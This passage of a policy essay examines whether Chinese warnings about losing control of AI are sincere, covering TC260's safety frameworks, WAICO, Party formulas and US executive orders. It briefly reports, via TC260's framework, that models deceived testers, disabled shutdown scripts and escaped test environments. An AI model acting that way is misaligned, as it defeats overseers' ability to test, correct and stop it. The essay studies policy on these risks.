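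The other two show why it helps to look at what people do as well as what they say. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain and later signed the same pause letter as Zeng, but his academy has not been a major source of safety research. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later and argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts talk about safety in order to join a global class of farsighted technologists. That suspicion fits Zhou less well, since his laboratory puts money and staff into safety research.

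Experts' views are not the state's. Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting the Party, though Logogram notes that they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its position. Their warnings therefore show only that the Party tolerates the subject, not that it agrees. The scientists also discuss risks other than loss of control. In April 2026, Yao and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Yaqin met Western colleagues in London for a dialogue on AI safety. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), their joint statement concerned cyberattacks and biological misuse.

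The scientists have some visible ways to reach the government. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Zhou's laboratory, published a commentary on version 2.0 on the CAC's website. Jiang reports that Wang described the framework's central aim as keeping the technology under human control, and included humanity's long-term survival among the things it protects. Xue has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Xi wrote Yao a public letter in June 2024 praising his teaching and research, though this doesn't show that Xi shares Yao's fears. Yao, Xue and Zeng are also among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded a center for international security at Tsinghua and has spent years in unofficial talks with Americans about AI. She knows how to reach senior officials, but as a career diplomat she would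 be just as useful to a government that wanted influence abroad.

Politburo study sessions, at which an expert lectures to the members, offer rare evidence of what China's leaders are told. The lecturer at the April 25, 2025 session on AI was Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University who is not one of the scientists best known for warning about AI. According to the official summary, Xi spoke mostly about self-reliance in chips and software and about putting AI to use. He also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He did not use the term "loss of control", so the session on its own is weak evidence that China's warnings reflect real concern.

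But each later use of the formula was more closely tied to loss of control. Xi used it again in his closed Politburo speech of January 2026, where he named technology getting out of control first among the dangers, and in Shanghai that July, where he applied it to AI itself. TC260 then repeated his Shanghai sentence almost word for word in version 3.0, under the principle on preventing loss of control, and added a reference to AI agents whose behavior gets out of control (智能体行为失控).

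TC260 adopted that principle in September 2025, four months before Xi's closed speech. This order is consistent with concern spreading from experts to leaders, though the same officials may have helped write both texts. The repetition in 2026 adds little evidence of sincerity, because a committee under the CAC would probably have copied Xi's sentence whatever its members thought.

### The Party's own reason to be afraid

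The Communist Party's interest in keeping power is a reason to think the warnings are sincere, even for a reader who distrusts everything Chinese officials say. The Party does not allow courts, newspapers, the army or large companies to become independent centers of power, and an AI system that escaped its operators would be outside the Party's control. Sheehan and Singer make this point briefly, listing among the Party's fears the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". On this argument, Chinese leaders could take loss of control seriously without caring about humanity or foreign opinion. They also can't be voted out, so they may expect to be in power when the consequences arrive.

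People in the Party's own institutions have begun to think about AI in terms of catastrophic accidents. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, warns of an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so the paper is not doctrine. But the comparison is a pointed one to make there, because the disaster did lasting damage to the Soviet leadership's credibility.

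One weakness of the argument from self-interest is that the Party could fear several kinds of loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the center that Fu founded, notes that Chinese writers have no established definition of *shikong* for AI. In general use, the word can mean that something no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. A chatbot that criticizes the Party would fit the first meaning, even if its operators could switch it off immediately. The Party already spends heavily on censorship, so loss of control in this first sense may well be its more pressing fear.

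Other governments, including the American one, would also lose power if AI escaped human control. Self-interest is therefore a reason to start with higher odds of real concern in both capitals, but it does little to distinguish China from the United States. A Party that feared losing control to AI also wouldn't necessarily slow down. It might demand more access to companies' models and more say over who can run them, while urging the same companies to build faster.

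## Do China's warnings serve a bid for global leadership?

China openly wants a leading role in setting the world's rules for AI. Since 2023 it has offered other governments a set of principles, a UN resolution, an action plan, a scheme for spreading AI through their economies and an international organization in Shanghai. The leadership reading also claims that Chinese officials warn of losing control of AI in order to win support for projects like these. If that were right, the warnings should be prominent in the documents China wrote for foreign governments, but they take up very little of the text.

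### From a set of principles to an organization

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's worldwide infrastructure program, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later Zhang, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the UN to circulate the text as a General Assembly document (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Zhang had compared AI to a runaway wild horse that July, but the Initiative's language is much calmer.

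The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens with "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and a call for equal emphasis on development and security. The ministry wants research organizations to make AI easier to explain, improve their data and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The statement about control is general and does not explain how people might lose it. Just before that statement, the ministry asks for AI technology to be made available on open-source terms and objects to "exclusive groups", "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", which are standard Chinese complaints about American policy.

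China then raised the issue of access to AI at the UN. On July 1, 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that China had introduced, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building here means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and technology to use AI. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), the aim was to close gaps in AI between and within countries. Loss of control was not part of that aim. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help and then criticized a proposed American rule that would restrict investment in Chinese AI.

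On July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, Geopolitechs reported. The plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), which supports an argument for sharing it. Only one of the plan's thirteen points is mainly about safety. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, Chinese officials presented WAICO as a "useful supplement" to the UN that would let each country develop AI to suit its own circumstances.

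China announced the "AI+" International Cooperation Initiative that September. The name comes from a domestic policy for using AI across the economy, and the international version is also about adoption. China took this plan to the UN instead of TC260's new safety framework, a choice that fits poorly with the view that its warnings serve a bid for global leadership.

The 2026 Shanghai conference produced a longer text, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). By a rough count, four of its fifteen numbered points deal mainly with danger. One repeats the 2023 formula that AI should always remain "under human control", and another covers terrorists and criminals. The other two, which are closer to loss of control, call for leading companies to develop frontier models "with prudence" and for clear limits on what AI agents may decide for themselves.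 The remaining eleven points cover topics such as innovation, open source, data, energy, trade and cultural diversity.

In his speech at the same conference, Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control, but the Chair's Statement, a diplomatic document, leaves out this more alarming wording. TC260 adopted it two months later in a domestic framework written mainly for Chinese engineers and regulators.

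### What WAICO can and cannot do

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that will guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

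Eight more countries soon joined the founders. Five of them, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, lists 16 countries from Asia (counting Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The list doesn't include any major Western democracies or India, the largest developing country. India has signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

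In remarks that PBS carried, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. WAICO may serve that purpose now, but Li proposed it about five months before the United States launched Pax Silica.

Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement gives WAICO four purposes, one of which is to address AI's risks together and promote safe and trustworthy AI. The other three are to make AI available to all, build an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for its development, and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

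Safety largely disappears from the list of what WAICO will do. The organization is to match supply with demand among its members, help them build capacity, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It will also support joint research and open-source work, promote global governance in line with the UN's efforts, and cooperate with other international bodies. None of these functions would let it test a model, inspect a laboratory or require a member to report an accident. SESEC's summary of WAICO's three work priorities (capacity, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN) has no safety item either. A safety function could still come later, since the common standards could cover safety and the Council, in which all members sit, may set up subsidiary bodies, but it would apply only to civilian AI.

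Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. That UN agency for mail sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from its own projects. Magliveras found no amounts for the dues in the agreement, which leaves the Council to set them.

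The Council decides by consensus where it can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 29 founders ratified and the minimum of 20 attended and voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is less than two-thirds.) But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and a quorum of three members is two, so China and one partner could in principle run the organization at the start.

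Outside observers are not sure how much WAICO will matter. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a private expert dialogue in which speakers saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Some of them also thought it had few African participants, but ten of the 29 founders are African. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, sees WAICO as a deliberate rival to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese chips, models and software. Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organizations but wants to see a broader membership before calling it a success.

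All this is good evidence that China wants influence over AI's rules and markets. It is much weaker evidence about why Chinese officials warn of loss of control, because China barely mentioned the subject while building the organization.

### Does safety language sell Chinese AI?

Colville makes the most developed case for a link between the warnings and China's ambitions. In a late 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville argues that Beijing sees AI mainly as a way to raise China's standing, and that the government's 2017 AI plan put international status ahead of both security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race and could have a "lead goose effect", in which the front bird of a flock sets the course for the rest. China has since set up cooperation frameworks through the UN, the BRICS group of large emerging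 economies and other bodies, and Colville sees these frameworks as channels for exporting Chinese products and rules together.

Colville argues that safety language makes wary foreigners more willing to accept Chinese AI exports. Colville's best evidence is an official "expert interpretation" that accompanied version 2.0 of TC260's framework. The interpretation says the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so lay "the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally".

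The quotation deserves some weight because it comes from a commentary on a framework whose main readers were Chinese. A government using safety language to win customers would have no reason to tell those customers so, but it might well tell its own companies. The earlier audience test, which supported the sincerity of Xi's closed speech to the Politburo, counts against the drafters here.

However, the commentary is about trust in "safety and compliance" generally. Foreign buyers want to know that a product won't leak their data or break their laws, and a national framework may reassure them about that. It is harder to see how a seller gains by warning that AI might copy itself and seize power from humans, or by reporting, as version 3.0 does, that models have deceived their testers and disabled their shutdown scripts. The export motive therefore explains some of the framework's contents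 much better than it explains the warnings about loss of control. It was also not the only motive suggested, since Wang Yingchun's commentary on version 2.0 had stressed human control instead.

Colville also reports that Chinese chatbots gave recipes for weapons and drugs after simple tricks, and doubts that Beijing would restrict the open models it promotes abroad. These points suggest that safety is a low priority, as the development-first reading holds. They don't show that officials invented their worries to win foreign customers.

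### What WAICO's members want

On September 23, 2026, Pakistan, one of WAICO's founders, told the UN Security Council that safety measures should not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune report, quotes the remark and interprets it as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls or on any rules that would favor a few top models over open ones. For Pakistan's government, the immediate danger is that richer countries will cite the risks of AI as a reason to keep it for themselves.

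Other governments seem to have similar priorities. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The result doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but governments are the ones that vote at the UN and sign agreements like WAICO's.

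China's offers match this demand closely. In his Shanghai address, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years, cooperation centers with six regional and international groups, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise to help anyone test a frontier model. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, thinks he aimed his lines about the diversity of civilizations at the many countries without frontier AI companies of their own, not at American policymakers.

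This audience gives China little reason to dwell on loss of control, and some reason to avoid the subject. The more dangerous frontier AI sounds, the stronger the case for licenses, closed models and export controls. Pakistan objected to such measures at the UN, and Xi had made a similar complaint in Shanghai. A country that wanted to lead a coalition for access would do best to reassure its partners that people will stay in charge and then discuss the training places.

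Most of the diplomatic texts make a general call for human control of AI, which commits nobody to anything. The call appeals even to governments that mainly want access to the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister, for example, told the Security Council that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control". A bid for leadership therefore explains China's stock phrase about human control quite well, but it does not explain why Xi went on to speak of forestalling loss of control, or why TC260 described models that escape their test environments.

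### Scientists abroad and the contrast with Washington

A defender of the leadership reading can reply that China has other audiences. Many Western scientists worry about loss of control, and some have influence with their governments and the press. Colville was responding to an opinion piece in Nature that urged other governments to "get on board" with WAICO because China took AI regulation so seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, who links China's new tone to its bid to lead, names as one audience the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who asked the UN for binding limits on AI in the Call for AI Red Lines. China also has CnAISDA, which gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to.

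Washington's own conduct makes China's bid for leadership easier. On September 24, 2026, a few hours after Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the development of AI must always be "under human control". Roytburg notes that speakers at the Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, and that the similarity let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi needed only one sentence to do this, and the Pakistani and Indonesian governments would not have objected to it.

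The reply has some force but does not fit the dates very well. China asked for AI to remain "under human control" in October 2023, when Biden was about to sign an order that described how a model might evade such control, so there was no contrast with Washington to exploit. The contrast became valuable after Trump revoked the order in January 2025, yet the Chair's Statement of July 2026 repeats the 2023 wording almost unchanged. Commentators who set China against the United States often choose a different subject. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents a choice between an open, inclusive approach under Chinese leadership and an American one that relies on export controls.

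Xi's own language became stronger in 2026, perhaps partly because he wanted to impress foreign scientists. But that motive can't explain his closed speech to the Politburo in January. It is a more plausible explanation for TC260's framework, whose latest English edition describes failures that any Western safety researcher would recognize, though Chinese standards writers have to work from the same passages.

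The motive could become easier to judge if China asked WAICO's Council to set up a group in which members reported cases of AI systems evading their operators. A government that cared only about leading the coalition would have little reason to propose such a group, because it would give Pakistan or Kenya almost none of the access they joined for and would oblige Chinese companies to admit embarrassing failures.

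## Does development come before safety in Chinese policy?

Chinese leaders put developing AI ahead of protecting against its dangers, at least for now. Sheehan and Singer, who took the warnings in TC260's safety framework seriously, still concluded in 2025 that Beijing gives more weight to opportunities than to risks "in both rhetoric and practice". Chinese advisers who defend this priority use the slogan 不发展是最大的不安全 ("lack of development is the greatest insecurity"). Its best-documented early use about AI is in the title of a magazine article by a law scholar, though foreign readers could easily mistake the slogan for state doctrine.

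### A scholar's headline

Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese expert on AI law, published the article in the business magazine Caijing on July 14, 2023. It explained the rules that the internet regulator (the CAC) and six other agencies had released the day before to govern generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Zhang wrote as an academic, not for the agencies. The phrase was already familiar, so someone may well have applied it to AI earlier. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls it a "long-standing CCP turn of phrase" that scholars and policy advisers often use about AI. They usually mean that China's worst danger is falling further behind the United States.

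In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules for generative AI that were much stricter than the final version. Developers would have had to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and of everything their models produced, a standard that *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, calls "effectively impossible". Chinese scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, and technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly for similar changes. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) points out that the final version came out a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the big technology firms. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese study of the episode, describes a sudden turn from control toward innovation.

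But the agencies left the slogan out of the rules. Article 3 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services calls for equal weight on development and *anquan*, a milder formula that Xi later repeated in Shanghai.

The episode shows growth taking priority over *anquan*, though *anquan* here mostly meant control over what chatbots say. Growth prevailed only partly, because the new rules kept firm censorship in place, as Teng (2023) reported. One change does matter for loss of control. *平衡与发展* (2023), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, notes that the final rules exempt research and any system that a company uses only internally. A model could therefore deceive its testers or break out of its test environment before its public release, when these rules would not yet apply. The drafters probably had compliance costs in mind rather than loss of control.

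### How to read a Party formula

Chinese officials reuse fixed phrases so often that small changes carry meaning. The standard phrase on this subject is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). It means that officials should pursue both goals, but it gives no rule for cases where the goals conflict, so a governor who wants a data center and a regulator who wants to delay a chatbot can both quote it. "Equal weight" at least rules out neglecting either goal. The slogan about lack of development goes further than either phrase because it counts growth as a kind of security, so it settles most conflicts in favor of growth.

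Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first. They suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. That may be right, but "development and security" is also the usual order in Chinese, so a Chinese name that put safety first would have been stronger evidence of the founders' priorities.

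The rank of the document also matters, since a decision of the Party's Central Committee carries far more authority than a ministry's rule, let alone a journal article. *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* (2025), by two scholars connected to the state's social science academy, builds a model of AI regulation around the "coordinating" formula. This shows that the phrase was accepted language, but it does not commit the government to anything. The order of signatures can also be informative. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules, after the CAC, and Carnegie treats this as a sign of the planners' growing influence over AI.

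Repetition matters most when higher authorities adopt a phrase. In September 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan issued ethical norms that called for keeping AI "always under human control". Two years later, Xi included the phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan considers this a significant promotion, from one ministry's nonbinding guidance to a principle endorsed by the top leadership. The slogan about lack of development has no comparable record. But a promoted phrase can still be vague, as the Party's older calls for "controllable" AI were.

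### AI risk in the Party's plans

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Its decision listed AI among the strategic industries China should promote. In a separate section on national security, the committee also promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan points out that this clause appears alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The committee dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere, so the oversight clause was apparently about large-scale threats to the public, not censorship.

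Official commentary did not settle which threats the committee meant. An explainer released with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu Province then wrote in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Those concerns are closer to loss of control, but a provincial official's article has much less authority than the decision it interprets.

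The domestic AI+ plan is mainly about growth. In mid-2025 Carnegie still called AI+ a "policy meme", a rallying cry that let local officials find money for AI projects. Liaoning Province, for example, said it would build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, turned the slogan into a plan for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Safety came last among the eight kinds of support that the plan promised. The State Council named opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination as risks, but not loss of control, though it repeated Xi's April call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

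The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, combines AI development with governance. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee asked officials to take a leading position in AI applications and to strengthen AI governance through laws and ethical guidelines. The recommendations' national security section listed AI with biology, nuclear technology and space as fields where China should build its security capabilities. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, said that November that China would continue to prioritize AI development during the plan period. When the government presented the finished plan in March 2026, the premier's annual work report promised to "deepen and expand" (深化拓展) AI+ (quoted in Chen and Yin, 2026).

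The planners also had a new reason to favor growth. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan notes that this was the first five-year plan since chatbots became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The Third Plenum covered all of national policy, including disasters, while the State Council wrote the AI+ plan to spread AI and naturally led with its benefits. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that concern fell. It is more telling that the State Council set numbers and dates for adoption but not for safety. This makes it clear when a provincial official has missed the 70% adoption target, but hard to say what would count as failing at "early warning".

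### Looser when behind, stricter when ahead

The balance between growth and control has changed several times since 2017. According to the Carnegie account, Beijing loosens its controls on AI when it feels technologically behind and tightens them when it feels strong. Economic conditions usually reinforce this pattern, because a government can restrain companies more easily when growth is high.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
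|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Annual growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021, after a weak 2020 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
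| Since early 2025 | Strong again | Weak | Unsettled |

Confidence returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones. For the first time since 2017, the two pressures pushed policy in opposite directions. Carnegie expected renewed confidence to make the government want tighter control again, and saw early signs of this in new labeling rules for AI-generated content and in reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports. It also expected the weak economy to restrain the government, and thought a recovery would make stricter rules more likely.

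The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it is not clear that China even sees itself as strong in AI. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that leading figures in Chinese AI warned in January that the gap with the best closed American models was still wide and might grow. By July, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) described Chinese frontier models as almost level with their Western rivals. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the state has become a part owner of DeepSeek, which gives officials more control over the company but also leads investors to expect state support for it. TC260 took loss of control more seriously in its September framework than it had before, but the framework is not binding, and China still has no comprehensive AI law. The state therefore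 tightened its control somewhat over a prized company, but did not generally shift its priority from growth to control.

Carnegie's forecast is hard to test, partly because nobody can measure how confident the leaders feel. Analysts have to infer this confidence from events and speeches, and sometimes from the very policies they want to explain. The paper also suggests that regulators may have loosened the rules because chatbots turned out to be less threatening than they had feared. A chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, describes a one-way shift from fragmented authority toward treating AI as a security matter, rather than a cycle.

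The cycle is also weak evidence of how Beijing views loss of control, because it mostly involved loosening and tightening regulation of companies and information. In 2023 and 2024, while Beijing was softening its rules for chatbots, China signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Central Committee called for AI safety oversight. Official interest in catastrophic risk therefore grew while the government felt it was behind.

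### Second place is still a place

A government can put development first and still recognize the danger. Even taken literally, the slogan means that lack of development is the *greatest* insecurity, not the only one. In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati describes security and development as "at once reinforcing and competing" goals in Chinese debates. They can reinforce each other because a country without its own strong models would depend on foreign ones and have little chance to study how such systems fail.

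The kind of growth also matters. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers, with some exceptions, talk less than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks) and compete more on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". In principle, China could spread today's models through its factories and hospitals while being careful with more powerful ones. But the 70% target covers AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots, and TC260 warned in 2026 about agents whose behavior gets out of control. Wider use of agents would create more opportunities for such failures.

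Chinese state media have also published the views of people who would put safety before development. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline continues "Better slow than sorry". In this interview, Yi Zeng explained to a People's Daily commentator why safety should be the top priority. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own, but it is unlikely to have printed them if the Party had settled the question.

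Xi has shown some restraint about AI growth, though for reasons other than safety. In July 2025 he asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) connects the remark to fears of duplicated projects, overcapacity and bad debts. According to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, the Party is also increasingly worried about unemployment and about public anxiety that AI will take jobs. Either worry could slow AI projects even if no one in Beijing were thinking about loss of control.

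The Chinese government is not known to have delayed or withdrawn a frontier model because people might lose control of it. The nearest parallel is its response to a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver-assistance software. In April 2025, after the crash, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and tightened its oversight of software updates. Officials put safety ahead of a favored industry, but only after people had died, and the danger was an ordinary accident.

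The Party can accept much larger losses when it cares enough. In the crackdown of the early 2020s, it was willing to sacrifice several industries worth tens of billions of dollars, and it destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring business. It has made no comparable sacrifice over loss of control, which suggests that it ranks this danger well below its main political goals. But Chinese leaders may not yet have had to choose between development and safety. When TC260 listed models that had escaped or resisted control, it did not identify any of them as Chinese.

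## What does the US turn to AI dominance say about its earlier warnings?

The US turn to AI dominance does not show that the earlier warning about loss of control was insincere, because voters had replaced the government that issued it. President Biden's officials attached their warning to a legal duty on AI companies, and President Trump ended that duty on his first day back in office. By the summer of 2026, Trump's own officials were asking to examine frontier models before release and had forced one company to take its best models offline.

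### What Biden's order required

The warning in Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 2023, was part of a legal definition. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, for instance by evading human control. Companies building or planning to build such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, they also had to report any tests they had run on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The government was therefore asking US companies for evidence about one of the main ways people could lose control of AI.

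Nobody can tell before training whether a model will deceive its makers, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip of the time, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching the higher threshold would have taken about 30,000 of them running for three months. That threshold was about five times the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4, by outside estimates.

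Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to inform the government, but they didn't need permission to train or release a model, and the order gave Commerce no power to stop a model that failed its tests. The burden on American companies was paperwork and some loss of secrecy.

Officials carried out much of this. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems, and Commerce ran a pilot survey that year. Commerce also housed the new US AI Safety Institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release. But Commerce never finalized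 the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024, which would have made companies report every quarter on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. It also left unfinished a rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models.

### From revocation to the Action Plan

Months before the election, the Republican Party pledged in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused the order of imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda on subjects such as climate and border policy, and gave no reason specific to AI.

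Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the January order as a reversal of "harmful Biden Administration AI policies", referring to harm to business and free speech. Neither of Trump's January orders discussed whether a model might evade human control, so neither disputed that it could.

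Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. He mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, though he allowed that some safety concerns were still valid. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China, India and dozens of other governments signed. The statement contained little about frontier risks. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign, complaining that the text did not deal adequately with national security. The US refusal is better evidence of the administration's attitude to international declarations than of its views on loss of control, though commentators often cite it as the moment when America abandoned AI safety.

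The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. In an opening quotation, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centers and selling American AI abroad.

Two short passages fit the slogan less well. In one, the drafters acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. They recommended a research program under DARPA, the military's research agency, on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), AI control and resistance to attack. Researchers use "AI control" to mean methods that keep a system from doing harm even if it is trying to, though the drafters did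 not define the term. In the other passage, they wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and assigned testing for these risks to CAISI, the renamed safety institute.

The risks listed there all involve hostile people: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and flaws hidden in foreign AI. Biden's definition had included models that evade their overseers. The plan has no equivalent item, although the research it recommends would be useful against that danger.

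### What hacking ability changed

By June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which he signed on June 2 after postponing it in May. He again refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promised to enhance "our global AI dominance". But he also ordered the security agencies to measure models' hacking abilities and arrange early access to the most capable ones.

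| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, set by classified tests |
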